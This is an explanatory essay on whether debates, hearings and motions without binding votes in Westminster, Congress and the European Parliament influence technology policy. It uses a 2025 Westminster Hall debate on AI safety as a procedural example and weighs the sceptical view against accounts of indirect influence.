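# How legislative debates without binding votes influence technology policy

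## What a legislative debate without a binding vote is

Much of what legislators do involves no vote that changes the law. They question ministers, hear witnesses, publish reports and pass motions that state an opinion. A non-binding forum is any parliamentary setting whose outcome places no legal duty on the government, even if members vote at the end. The House of Commons and the House of Lords both have such forums, and committee hearings in the US Congress and many resolutions of the European Parliament belong to the same category. Legislators often discuss a new technology in these settings well before anyone drafts a bill about it, and sometimes nobody ever drafts one. It is hard to tell whether these discussions affect policy, and understanding why takes some knowledge of the procedures.

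### One debate in Westminster Hall

Westminster Hall is the second debating chamber of the Commons. Any MP may take part, and the quorum is three. On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate there on AI safety. The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

MPs can get a slot in three ways. For Tuesdays and Wednesdays they apply to the Speaker's Office, which holds a ballot, according to UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates*. Mohamed's ninety-minute debate was one of these. Mondays are for petitions. Once a petition on Parliament's website passes 100,000 signatures, the Petitions Committee, a group of MPs, considers it for a debate of up to three hours, though visitors should not expect a vote on what the petitioners want, according to UK Parliament's *Petition debates*. The Backbench Business Committee,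 which finds time for MPs who hold no ministerial or front-bench post, shares Thursday afternoons with a committee of select committee chairs. UK Parliament's *How to apply for a Backbench Business Committee debate* instructs applicants to give a short, neutral title. An MP who wants to move a motion that expresses an opinion has to ask for time in the main chamber instead. Government departments have to respond to all these debates, although ministers do not choose the subjects.

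Mohamed moved "That this House has considered AI safety." The wording is deliberately bland. MPs in Westminster Hall used to debate a motion to adjourn the sitting. In February 2015 the Commons took up a proposal (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2015) to replace it with "has considered" motions, provided the wording stayed neutral. Paul Evans, a Commons clerk, had told the Procedure Committee, the MPs who review the House's rules, that Westminster Hall should not "pretend to be a place where substantive decisions were taken". The government of the day would then face no unwelcome motions there.

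He spoke for about twenty-four minutes, with interruptions from colleagues. The Chair gave the other backbenchers three minutes each so that the party spokespeople could begin at 3.28, and at 3.48 the minister, Kanishka Narayan, rose to reply for the government. The Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), which civil servants use to brief their ministers, recommends that the minister speak for no more than ten minutes and that the MP who opened the debate have two minutes at the end. Narayan spoke for eight minutes and refused one intervention because his time was running out. He promised to look further at sign language standards and at health advice from chatbots. He answered Mohamed's main request, for an AI bill, by saying that the government does not speculate on legislation. A minister who has no answer to hand can also promise a letter, and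 officials then put a copy in the House library for everyone who took part.

Mohamed spoke last. The Chair then asked whether the House had considered AI safety, and the motion passed because nobody objected. Under the rules in UK Parliament's *Sittings in Westminster Hall*, a resolution reached there counts as a resolution of the whole House. The Commons is therefore on record as having considered AI safety, without having taken a position on it.

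If an MP had called out "No" and persisted, the Chair could not have held a vote, because the Commons' rules on divisions (the recorded votes for which MPs file through lobbies) do not apply in Westminster Hall. A contested question "shall not be decided" there. The Chair reports the matter to the House, where MPs can settle it without further debate if someone moves a motion to do so. A majority against Mohamed's motion would have established only that the House had not considered AI safety.

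### Committees, peers, Washington and Brussels

A select committee is a cross-party group of members that investigates a topic over far more time than Westminster Hall allows. According to UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee*, a committee usually chooses a topic, invites written submissions, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report with recommendations. The government "must" respond formally and "should" do so within two months, but it need not accept the recommendations. For *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, launched its inquiry in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions, held ten sessions with witnesses and reported on 14 September 2026.

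The *2014 Osmotherly Rules*, the government's guidance for officials who deal with committees, set a target of two months for that reply. Departments may ask for longer if they explain why, or send an interim answer, but should go past six months only in exceptional circumstances. The guidance sets no penalty for lateness, and departments are often late. In a written answer of March 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026) reproduces, the Leader of the Lords counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that the government had not answered in the recommended time. The government may reject every recommendation, but replying still takes some effort. Unlike an eight-minute speech in Westminster Hall, a reply that contains new policy or touches another department's responsibilities is likely to need ministers' collective agreement.

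The House of Lords has its own format, the question for short debate. A peer puts a question to the government and has ten minutes to introduce it, other speakers share the remaining time equally, and a minister speaks last, for up to twelve minutes. The debate takes an hour, or ninety minutes if it comes at the end of the day. The questioner has no right of reply because nobody has moved a motion. Most longer debates in the Lords are on a motion to "take note" of a subject. Peers usually agree to these motions because, as the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons explains to officials, opposing them has neither advantage nor significance. A peer who wants the House to state an opinion has to table a resolution, which is rarer and can go to a vote.

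Congressional hearings resemble select committee sessions more than debates. A committee or subcommittee of the House of Representatives or the Senate calls witnesses, who usually submit written testimony, summarise it aloud and then take questions from members in short turns. A legislative hearing covers a bill, or an area where members may want one. An oversight hearing covers an agency's conduct, the working of an existing law or, quite often, an industry. Members don't make decisions at either kind of hearing. If the committee wants to advance a bill, it holds a separate meeting, called a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Agencies don't have to provide any equivalent of the two-month response after a hearing, although members commonly send written questions.

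A committee of Congress can issue a subpoena, a formal order to appear or hand over documents. If a witness defies it, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to find that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to order the witness to comply. A committee can therefore force a chief executive to explain a product under oath, but it cannot force the company to change the product by holding a hearing.

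The European Parliament is an unusual case because it does vote, though the vote isn't binding. On most subjects only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law, so members who want one have to ask the Commission. A parliamentary committee gets permission from the leaders of the political groups to draw up an own-initiative report, a member drafts it, colleagues amend it, and the full Parliament adopts it as a resolution. Under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, the Commission then has three months to state in writing what it has done about Parliament's requests, including those it has declined. Parliament can make a stronger request for a legislative proposal under Article 225 of the EU's main operating treaty if a majority of all members, not just those present, votes for it. The Commission may still refuse, but the treaty requires it to give reasons.

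### Votes that bind nobody

A legislative debate without a binding vote may end with no vote, as in Westminster Hall, or with a vote that has no legal force, as with the European resolution and the British opposition day motion. People tend to confuse the two, and the difference has caused quarrels over opposition day motions.

Opposition parties in the Commons choose the subject of debate on 20 days in each session, with 17 days for the largest party and three for the second largest. They usually table a motion that states a definite opinion, and MPs can vote on it in the ordinary way. If it passes, the House has expressed a view but the law does not change, because a statute needs the agreement of both Houses and the monarch's assent.

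For a long time, governments routinely voted against such motions. But Theresa May's Conservatives lost their majority in June 2017, and on 13 September they faced two Labour motions, on health workers' pay and student fees, that their Democratic Unionist allies intended to support. According to Civil Service World's *Leadsom defends Tory abstentions in pay cap vote*, Conservative MPs had orders to abstain, and both motions passed. In a debate the following month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Policy on the Proceedings of the House Debate* (2017), the Liberal Democrat Alistair Carmichael observed that ministers had relied on a working majority to claim control of committees on 12 September and no longer had one the next day. In October the Commons passed a Labour motion on universal credit, the main working-age benefit, by 299 to 0. The Speaker demanded that ministers explain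 how they meant to proceed.

On 26 October 2017, Andrea Leadsom, then Leader of the House, said that when the Commons approves an opposition motion, the relevant minister will make a statement in response within 12 weeks (Parallel Parliament, 2017). PoliticsHome's *Fury as government offers three month window to respond* quotes a Labour MP accusing ministers of treating Parliament with "contempt". A defeat in the main chamber therefore led to roughly the same response as a select committee report, a reply by a deadline, though the deadline was longer.

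Governments since then have sometimes abstained and sometimes voted. In January 2021 the Conservatives, by then with a large majority, abstained and let a motion on universal credit pass by 278 to 0. The Labour government elected in 2024 has used its majority to defeat or rewrite opposition motions. On 24 March 2026 it defeated a Conservative motion regretting a late defence investment plan by 303 votes to 97, according to *Opposition Day Motion* (2026) from TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks MPs' votes. On the day of Mohamed's debate it rewrote an opposition motion on seasonal work, carrying its amendment by 316 to 96, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Government Amendment to Opposition day debate on seasonal work* (2025). Whether the Commons ends up with an opinion at odds with the government's therefore depends largely on what the government's business managers prefer that week.

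Unlike the universal credit vote, two kinds of opposition motion have binding effects. One changes the Commons' own timetable. A February 2026 motion on children's online safety, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Opposition Day* (2026), would have suspended for one day the rule that gives government business priority, but the government defeated it by 280 to 68. The other is the "humble address", an old form of motion that MPs use to demand papers from the government, as the Institute for Government's *What is a motion?* explains. In December 2018 the Commons found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit that such a motion had demanded, and the government published the advice the next day. Neither kind makes policy directly, but a party that controls a day of the timetable can use it to pass a bill.

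### What would count as influence

Influence here means the difference between what policy became and what it would have been without the debate. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the debate. If a government does roughly what MPs asked for in one of these forums, even a year later, the debate had no influence if the government would have acted anyway, however closely the new policy matches the speeches. Influence can also be missed, because a debate that persuades a department to drop a bad plan leaves no visible result.

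The most common pitfall is the selection effect, a false sign of influence that arises because forums take up matters that were about to change anyway. The procedures described above make some selection almost certain. Parliament's staff admit a topical question for short debate in the Lords only if the subject has recently appeared in at least two mainstream news outlets, and a petition needs 100,000 signatures before it is automatically considered for a debate. Ministers are already under pressure on subjects that meet these conditions, so one would expect policy to change on them more often than on undebated subjects, even if the debates had no effect. Selection can also make a forum look weaker than it is, because MPs who have failed to persuade a minister in private may turn to a debate as a last resort.

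The best way to test a causal claim about a single case is process tracing, which means checking timing, content, rival causes and the testimony of the people who decided. In a hypothetical case, an MP holds a debate in March about delivery drones over school playgrounds. In June the transport department bans low flights near schools, and she claims credit.

Officials had drafted a drone ban in January, before the MP applied for a debate slot, so she did not start the work. A draft from the week after she won the slot would have been harder to interpret, since officials sometimes act because they expect questions. The January draft only set a minimum height, while the June version also forbids flights during school hours, which she had proposed in her speech. A drone fell into a playground one Sunday in April, which may well explain why the ban came so quickly but is unlikely to explain the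 clause about school hours. The official who wrote that clause remembers taking it from the debate transcript, and an email from the time supports this. The minister's thanks to the MP are weak evidence because ministers routinely thank people. The debate therefore added one clause to a ban that was coming anyway, which is a real effect but much smaller than the one described in the MP's newsletter.

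There are three views of how non-binding forums affect policy. The first is that they change little, and governments answer politely and do what they already meant to do. The second is that they seldom win a direct concession but change policy in other ways. For example, they affect which problems a government takes up (agenda-setting), and they lead officials and companies to make changes in advance because they expect to be questioned (anticipated reactions). The third is that debate changes what a government does only when it carries a credible threat that a law, an amendment or a budget cut will follow if nothing changes.

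## The view that such debates change little

Sceptics argue that because these debates oblige nobody to act, a government needs some other reason to change its plans, and they find the proposed reasons weak. Ministers can ignore speeches. Members get most of what they want from speaking whether or not policy changes, and they know less about the subject than the officials and companies they question. Sceptics conclude that when policy does move in the direction a debate favoured, it was probably moving that way already. They draw on several authors, not all of whom would accept this conclusion.

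### Governments can afford to ignore talk

In Britain the government usually has a majority in the Commons. Bates, Thompson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Still deviant?* that government MPs also nearly always outnumber the others on select committees, which cannot propose amendments to bills. Ministers sometimes do not even reply to a committee's report.

In *The Blunders of our Governments*, the British political scientists Anthony King and Ivor Crewe study twelve domestic failures of British governments, including the poll tax of the 1980s and a public-private partnership for the London Underground. openDemocracy's review of the book quotes their verdict that Parliament is "much of the time, either peripheral or totally irrelevant". They compare it to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did not bark. According to a review in the Law Gazette, Parliament did debate some of these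 policies heatedly, but it had only a minor role in formulating them.

A US president does not need a majority in Congress to run the departments. In 1885 Woodrow Wilson, who later became president, complained that committees of Congress could give orders but could not supervise the officials who carried them out. He wrote that officials disgraced by an investigation often kept their jobs. But Wilson only partly supports the sceptics, because he wanted Congress to talk more. He thought informing the public about the work of government mattered even more than making laws.

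The evidence from blunders has an obvious selection problem, because King and Crewe chose only cases that went wrong. A bad plan that ministers dropped after a rough committee session never became a blunder, so it could not appear in the book. The twelve failures therefore cannot show how often Parliament prevents a blunder. A sceptic can accept this and still ask for a list of the plans that ministers dropped.

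The claim that debates influence policy faces a different objection in the United States, where Congress can do more than talk. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, published in *Regulation* in 1982, argues that Congress steers agencies through incentives that the public rarely notices. Subcommittees reward cooperative agencies with money, and oversight committees influence who gets appointed to run them. On this account, an agency may look independent only because it has already learned what its overseers want.

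Terry Moe, a political scientist, attacked this theory of "congressional dominance" in a 1987 article. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, summarizes his argument. Cutting a budget requires agreement between committees and the full chamber, and it is a strange way to punish an agency for enforcing a law too weakly. The threat of a new law is weak because Congress struggles to pass one. Presidents choose the appointees and usually get their way. If Moe is right, the binding powers behind a hearing are weaker than they look. Even if he is wrong, a sceptic can argue that the agency is responding to the money and the appointments, and might have done so without a hearing.

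### Members gain from the speech itself

The standard explanation for why legislators would keep holding these debates if they achieve so little comes from the political scientist David Mayhew, who assumes in *Congress* that members want above all to win re-election. One way to pursue this is to claim credit for something the government did. This works for a dam in the member's own district, but few voters will believe that one member out of 535 curbed inflation. On large questions it is easier to take a position, acting in Mayhew's words as "a speaker rather than a doer". He defines taking a position as publicly stating a judgement on anything likely to interest people who matter politically.

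Mayhew describes a congressman who told people at home that he had sponsored an act. He gradually noticed that his sponsorship made no impression on them. They cared that the act might help people, so he stopped mentioning his sponsorship and stressed his support. If voters do not distinguish between a member who got a law passed and one who merely approved of it, members have little electoral reason to do the harder work of getting laws passed.

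Ju Yeon Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* measures grandstanding in committee hearings. Park collected the transcripts of 12,820 House of Representatives hearings from 1997 to 2016, which contain just over a million statements by members. She counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass the witness. Factual descriptions and real requests for information were at the other end of the scale.

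To score the statements, Park drew a sample of 3,000 paragraphs and showed online workers two at a time, asking which was closer to grandstanding. Only 169 of 387 volunteers passed the qualifying test. Each paragraph went through 20 comparisons, which determined its score. Park then trained a set of statistical models on 2,700 of the paragraphs. Their predictions for the remaining 300 had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' scores. The models scored all the other statements on a scale from 0 to 100.

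Members grandstanded more when they had less power to legislate. The same member's grandstanding score was 0.6 points higher in the minority party than in the majority when different parties held the House and the presidency, and 1.3 points higher when one party held both. These shifts are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points over time. The gaps between committees were larger. Ordinary members of the four most powerful committees, where the chair introduces most of the important bills, scored 47.9 there and 45.4 in their other committees. Members of committees on foreign affairs and national security, areas the president dominates, scored 46.6 there and 44.6 elsewhere. The Armed Services Committee was an exception, with a low score, which Park suggests is because it has to consider a defence bill every year.

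Sceptics will say that members grandstand when they cannot do anything else, but the figures also mean that the same members ask more real questions when they have a bill to work on. Park's scores only rank statements against each other, so they do not measure what share of hearing time goes on grandstanding. She regards her results as descriptive evidence, since nobody assigned members to committees at random.

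Position-taking does seem to win votes. Mayhew thought its electoral effect very hard to measure, but *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) tested it with the same set of hearings. Members who grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress tend to gain vote share, according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), which reported the result before the paper was published.

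Technology hearings may be especially prone to grandstanding. *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more of it in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how a policy is working, and most hearings on a new technology are likely to be about problems. The paper opens with the January 2024 Senate hearing at which several technology company chiefs answered questions about social media and the exploitation of children.

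None of this settles whether grandstanding affects policy. A senator who wants to be on the evening news may ask the question a company least wants to answer, and the company may change its product to avoid being asked again. The sceptics' best reply is that senators have little incentive to follow up. They get their publicity on the day of the hearing, and checking six months later whether the company kept its promise takes staff time and makes no news, so the company has little reason to expect a check.

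This part of the case is about Washington and applies only partly to Westminster. British voters choose a party more than a person, so an MP who speaks for three minutes in Westminster Hall can expect little reward at the polls. Some MPs presumably attend because they care about the subject. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that the debates change much, because an MP's sincerity puts no pressure on a minister.

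### Witnesses know more than their questioners

Ministers arrive with a department's briefing and company chiefs with a legal team, while the MP questioning them may be new to the subject. Bates and colleagues report that half of all select committee members leave within about two years, and a quarter stay for only about one.

Dunleavy argues in *How effective are the Commons' two committee systems at scrutinising government policy-making?* that committees collect evidence full of claims and counter-claims that they have neither the staff nor the expertise to test, so they end up judging what sounds plausible. Witnesses must answer questions but can plead ignorance without penalty, and some company witnesses have made it plain that they do not intend to be frank.

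Legislators do not need to know more than a witness if they can call another witness who does. Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. A company's critics can be among them. Sceptics will want to know who these witnesses are and whether members can judge between them. According to Dunleavy, almost half of those who gave evidence in person in the Commons session of 2013–14 came from in and around government.

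A better objection is that money can close the gap in expertise. Dunleavy describes the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending and can draw on the National Audit Office, a body with 800 professional staff that publishes about 60 value-for-money reports a year. The committee's members use these audits to question officials. But the auditors report after the government has spent the money, and other select committees get little of their help. The sceptic's claim is therefore sound for most committees as they now work, but weaker as a claim about what committees could do. It hardly applies to questions that do not require expertise, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice to a child.

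### Changes that were coming anyway

If ministers have little reason to listen, and members have neither the incentive nor the knowledge to make them listen, then a policy that matches a committee's request is more likely to be a coincidence or the result of some other pressure than a concession.

Committees sometimes write "chaff" recommendations, which ask ministers to do some small thing they already want to do. Dunleavy writes that MPs and Commons officials freely admit this is an accepted art. Chaff makes the committee look cooperative, and it lets government MPs sign a report that criticises ministers elsewhere, because ministers can accept part of it. Later counts of accepted recommendations will therefore include these recommendations too.

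Moe found a larger case of misplaced credit at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Earlier studies had used it to show that Congress controls the bureaucracy. In Moe's account, as summarised in notes on his article, the commission had for years been mainly a source of jobs for politicians' supporters. After a report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader exposed this, two successive chairs appointed by President Nixon dismissed the patronage staff and made the commission an active regulator. Congress largely went along, though many members were sorry to lose the jobs. A researcher who looked only at Congress and the agency would have missed Nixon's role.

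Answering this objection requires comparing matters that received a hearing with similar matters that did not. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2017) made this comparison for more than 14,000 alleged failings by US agencies and found that those with a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur. This is the hardest result for a sceptic to explain. A sceptic could reply that committees pick the failings that are easiest to fix, in ways the data do not capture, or that Feinstein himself attributes the effect to an implicit threat of legislation rather than to talk alone.

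### How much the argument proves

The four claims make a good case that debates rarely decide anything. A minister who has settled on a policy, has a majority and faces no vote can usually keep that policy unchanged after a ninety-minute debate in Westminster Hall.

Debates may still influence policy quite a lot even though ministers can ignore them, since a minister may find it easier to give way on something he does not much care about. They can also have influence even if, as sceptics claim, most of their apparent successes would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that MPs debate 100 subjects in a year and get the change they wanted on 25, while similar changes happen on 20 of 100 comparable subjects that nobody debated. Then 20 of the 25 apparent successes would have happened without a debate, but debate would still have changed policy on the other five.

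A few ministerial reversals of a particular kind would refute the claim that debates without binding votes never matter, though not the claim that they seldom do. In each case, the minister would have refused a request in writing and then granted it after a debate, with no vote in prospect and no scandal in between, and the department's own papers would give the debate as the reason.

To test whether such debates change little, someone would have to compare debated and undebated subjects on a large scale. The Westminster Hall ballot offers a way to do this, because chance helps to decide which subjects MPs debate. A researcher could take the applications that won and lost in the same week and check a year later how many in each group had got what the MP wanted. If the winners did clearly better, that would be evidence against the sceptics' view. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting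 a difference as small as 25% against 20%, the researcher would need about 1,100 applications in each group. Losing MPs often try again, which would blur the comparison. The test would also miss anticipated reactions, because they would affect winners and losers alike.

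## The view that they change policy by other routes

Defenders of these forums think much of Parliament's influence comes from anticipated reactions, which the ballot test would miss. In *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, the British political scientists Russell and Cowley (2015) draw on four large datasets and more than 500 interviews. They argue that critics focus too much on the moment of decision and on visible results, and so overlook private negotiation and the changes ministers make in advance. If they are right, MPs can influence policy even when a minister refuses every request they make in a debate.

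Debates without binding votes could change policy in four ways. Officials may change a plan before anyone questions them about it. A minister may learn something new. MPs may make an idea familiar enough for a government to adopt it years later. A minister's answer may also limit what the minister can do later, because other people can quote it. Each of these should leave evidence to look for, and sceptics have a reply to each.

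### Officials who expect questions

In the 1930s, the German-American political scientist Carl Friedrich illustrated anticipated reactions with a story about Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Asked in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the almost daily discussions in which officials considered how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves. Because officials had already allowed for these reactions, they seldom had to retreat.

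In a modern department the process might start when a select committee announces an inquiry. According to Civil Service World's *Select committees*, officials can be involved throughout, from drafting the written evidence to carrying out the changes the government accepts. In the House of Commons Liaison Sub-Committee's *The effectiveness and influence of the Select Committee system* (2019), Una O'Brien, the top civil servant at the Department of Health until 2016, said the best advice she ever received was to list the questions she hoped nobody would ask and work out her answers. This sent officials back to colleagues and ministers to find out where the policy was weak. Charles Clarke, a former cabinet minister, said that having to approve his department's draft replies to committees forced everyone to settle what they really thought. The last step is to fix the weakness before the hearing,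 because a sound policy is easier to defend.

If officials changed a policy because they expected awkward questions about it, the department's files should contain a draft from before the announcement, a briefing that flags the question, and a new draft from before the hearing that fixes the problem. Officials should also have left similar weaknesses in policies that nobody was about to ask about. Companies can behave the same way, and Instagram's decision to pause a children's version of its app days before a Senate hearing in September 2021 may be an example.

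The evidence that British governments adjust policy in advance comes largely from binding votes. The Labour government lost 458 votes in the House of Lords between 1999, when most hereditary peers left, and 2010. Russell (2015) reports that these defeats rose at first and then gradually fell. She thinks they almost certainly fell because ministers had learned what the Lords would accept. Government MPs rebelled in 28% of Commons votes between 2005 and 2010, and ministers struck deals with them or withdrew bills to avoid losing.

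A sceptic will not find this very persuasive, because the government has far more reason to appease a peer who can amend a bill than an MP who gets three minutes to speak in a Westminster Hall debate. Friedrich's own example has the same problem. He thought that Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary in 1914, fatally delayed saying whether Britain would fight alongside France because he believed the announcement would bring down the Cabinet. Grey was afraid of losing office, which is a worse prospect than an embarrassing debate.

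One of Russell's findings is more relevant to debates without binding votes. She and her colleagues studied 12 government bills and counted 117 substantive amendments that ministers had made under pressure from parliamentarians. At least 50 of these came partly from select committee recommendations. But other MPs and peers could have proposed the same recommendations as amendments, so the finding doesn't show how much influence the recommendations would have had without the possibility of a vote.

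Officials have told interviewers that they fear appearing before committees, but they can respond by preparing better answers instead of changing the policy. Sir Richard Mottram, the top civil servant in several departments between 1992 and 2007, told the House of Commons Liaison Sub-Committee that competent officials should always be able to defeat MPs on detail. O'Brien's list of dreaded questions produces answers, but it may or may not improve the policy.

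Expecting criticism can also make government worse. Norton's *Departmental Select Committees* quotes a 1918 report by Viscount Haldane's committee on the machinery of government. The committee favoured select committees for each department because it thought better-informed MPs would let officials spend more effort on constructive work and less on fending off criticism, much of it ill-informed. Officials who make a plan timid because they expect an ignorant question have also been influenced.

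These changes are hard to see because an official who has anticipated the question well never has to retreat in public. Participants may not notice them either. When the sub-committee asked for examples of inquiries that had made a difference, O'Brien said she had plenty to choose from. Mottram credited the Public Administration Committee with helping to bring about a code for the civil service, but he could not think of a departmental committee that had made a good impact. A sceptic can take his answer as evidence that departmental committees have little effect, while a follower of Friedrich can reply that Mottram, like Crowe, anticipated questions so routinely that he no longer noticed doing it.

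If an argument can explain both a concession and the absence of one, it may explain neither. Friedrich's more careful rule was that someone who has visibly forced at least one reversal probably influences many other decisions as well. This rule gives no reason to suspect hidden influence in a forum that has never visibly changed a minister's mind.

### What a minister can learn from a debate

MPs may know less than officials about a department's work, but O'Brien said that every committee member brings experience from a constituency and that many have been ministers. The Public Accounts Committee sometimes heard from patients in the hour before it questioned officials, who then had to respond without preparation to what they had just heard.

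For a debate to change policy by informing a minister, an MP must know or find out something that the minister does not know. The MP must have a reason to say it, and the minister must have a reason to believe it. The information must also be important enough to change the minister's decision. If this happened, government files should include a paper written after the debate that relies on a case or argument missing from earlier papers.

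*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) models a legislature in which a committee can spend resources to learn exactly what each policy would do. The full chamber sees whether the committee has done this research but not what it has learned. If the chamber can amend the committee's bill freely, the committee words its proposal so that the chamber can only roughly infer the facts. The chamber then decides with incomplete information, and the committee gains little from the research, so it often does none. If the chamber must accept or reject the bill as written, the committee has more influence and so more reason to do the research.

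A minister is at least as free to reject a select committee's proposals as a chamber that can amend at will, so by this logic the committee has little reason to become expert. However, Gilligan and Krehbiel also found that committees learn more when they want roughly what the decision-maker wants and when expertise is easy to acquire. Select committees are given much of their expertise by the people who send them evidence. A well-informed report is therefore still possible under the model, particularly on subjects where the committee and the minister share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it.

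Whether the minister should believe what she hears is a separate problem. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself help or harm the speaker, although it may affect what the listener does. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2002) distinguishes deliberation, where the people talking also vote on the outcome, from debate more broadly, where somebody else may decide. Westminster Hall debates are of the broader kind. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by behaving differently, and the paper notes that cheap talk always has one in which speeches reveal nothing. In this equilibrium, the minister ignores the MPs because they would say the same things whatever they knew, and the MPs have no reason to be more candid because she ignores them.

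*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played two committee members who passed information to a legislature. Under one set of rules, the legislature could then do whatever it liked, which is roughly a minister's position after a debate without a binding vote. The members improved the legislature's decisions even though they were biased, but the more extreme their biases, the less information reached the legislature.

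Here is an example with invented numbers. A minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a new type of home battery is a serious fire risk. She knows from experience that MPs of all parties agree that a product like this is dangerous 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it is not. Out of 100 such products, 20 would be dangerous, and MPs would agree that 16 of those were. They would also agree that 16 of the 80 safe products were dangerous. They would therefore be right in half of the 32 cases where they agreed, so if they agree that the battery is dangerous, the minister should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%.

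The same calculation is quicker in odds. The minister starts with odds of one to four that a product is dangerous. MPs agree about real dangers four times as often as they agree about false ones, so she multiplies by four and gets one to one. If the MPs do not agree, she should be reassured, because only four of the remaining 68 products, or about 6%, are dangerous.

Suppose instead that the only speaker is an MP who denounces every new product. He speaks against all 20 dangerous products and all 80 safe ones, so the ratio is one and the minister's estimate stays at 20%. The MP may be right about the battery, and may even have excellent evidence, but the minister cannot tell this from his alarm alone.

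Moving the minister from 20% to 50% does not guarantee a change of policy. The debate produces a recall if she would order one at 30%, but not if she would need 60%. Debates should therefore matter most when a minister is already close to acting, which is also when a sceptic will say that she would have acted anyway.

The ratio of four can also be questioned. Agreement between parties is informative partly because a government MP who joins in annoys the colleagues who hand out promotions, whereas an opposition MP gains from raising the alarm whether or not there is a fire risk. On a popular cause, though, no MP risks anything by agreeing, so agreement is less informative. The MPs may also all have read the same newspaper story about a burning garage. If the minister read it too, her 20% estimate already took it into account, and hearing it again from six MPs should not change that estimate.

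Outsiders cannot see a minister revise an estimate, and she has little reason to announce that a backbencher told her something her department had missed. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, based on more than forty interviews, argues similarly that government as a whole has little to gain from evaluations that credit committees with an improvement. The best evidence would be briefing papers from before and after the debate, which departments do not usually publish.

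### Ideas that wait for their moment

Ministers cannot attend to most of the problems in front of them, and when one suddenly gets their attention, they have little time to design a solution. The American political scientist John Kingdon built a theory of agenda-setting around this problem in 1984. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that attention jumps from one subject to another, while a workable proposal takes years or decades to develop. Kingdon described ideas as floating in a "policy primeval soup", where someone proposes an idea, others modify it, and people who would once have rejected it get used to it. He called this softening up. When a disaster or a change of government then opens a brief "window", whoever already has an acceptable proposal can get it through.

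Parliamentary debate is an obvious place for softening up. Suppose an MP proposes a licence for some new technology and the minister rejects it. A committee takes up the idea, and the government must explain in writing why it disagrees, so an official has to think about how a licence would work. The proposal loses its weakest features. Five years later there is an accident, the minister needs a policy quickly, and the licence proposal is ready. If this is what happened, the eventual policy should contain details worked out in the earlier debates, and the official's old assessment should be among the papers the minister saw. Proposals of similar merit that nobody had aired should have done worse.

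As an example, Clarke told the sub-committee that hearings on special needs education in 1980–81 had laid the ground for a new legal framework, and Parliament did pass an Education Act on the subject in 1981. But an official inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had already recommended much of that framework in 1978. The hearings may have shaped the Act or helped it pass, but the idea cannot have come from them.

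Ministers sometimes start the softening up themselves. Clarke said that ministers planning a reform may encourage a committee to examine the problem, so that its work can "pave the way". The MPs are then promoting the minister's idea, but they still influence policy if he could not have got the reform through without them. The minister also cannot control what they find. Clarke once encouraged the Home Affairs Committee to look into foreign prisoners, and he called it a boomerang that he had lived with ever since.

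The strongest objection to such stories is that they are easy to construct afterwards. MPs hold so many debates that for almost any new policy someone can find a speech that proposed it. Cairney, who admires Kingdon's theory, complains that most scholars apply it superficially because its metaphors are so flexible. A proper test would count the ideas that MPs raised just as often but that never became policy. Even when an idea is familiar, a government must still choose it over its rivals, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats that step as the measure of success. Kingdon compared the people who promote ideas in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that their success depends mostly on circumstances. Cairney reports that later studies of smaller countries and regional governments found that individuals can matter more there.

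The long delay makes this the hardest kind of influence to trace. By the time the window opens, the MP may have lost her seat and the official may have moved to another department. Think tanks, journalists and companies will have been circulating the same idea in the meantime, so the person who writes the policy may not know where the idea came from.

### Words that people can quote back

Hansard, the official record of Parliament, publishes ministers' answers to questions. Campaigners can quote an answer in a press release, and a committee can read it out to the minister's successor. If the answer was a definite promise, the government must keep it, explain why it hasn't, or look dishonest. Evidence of this influence would be a promise that was not government policy before the debate, a later letter or report that quotes it, and a decision for which officials gave the promise as a reason.

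A court can sometimes use the record too. In *Pepper v Hart* (1992), teachers at an independent school disputed the tax on the reduced fees they paid for their own sons. The tax law was ambiguous, but during the bill's passage in 1976 a Treasury minister had told MPs how it would apply to people in the teachers' position. The law lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the teachers. They held that judges may consult Hansard if a statute is ambiguous, obscure or leads to an absurd result, provided that the statement they rely on is clear and comes from a minister or another promoter of the bill.

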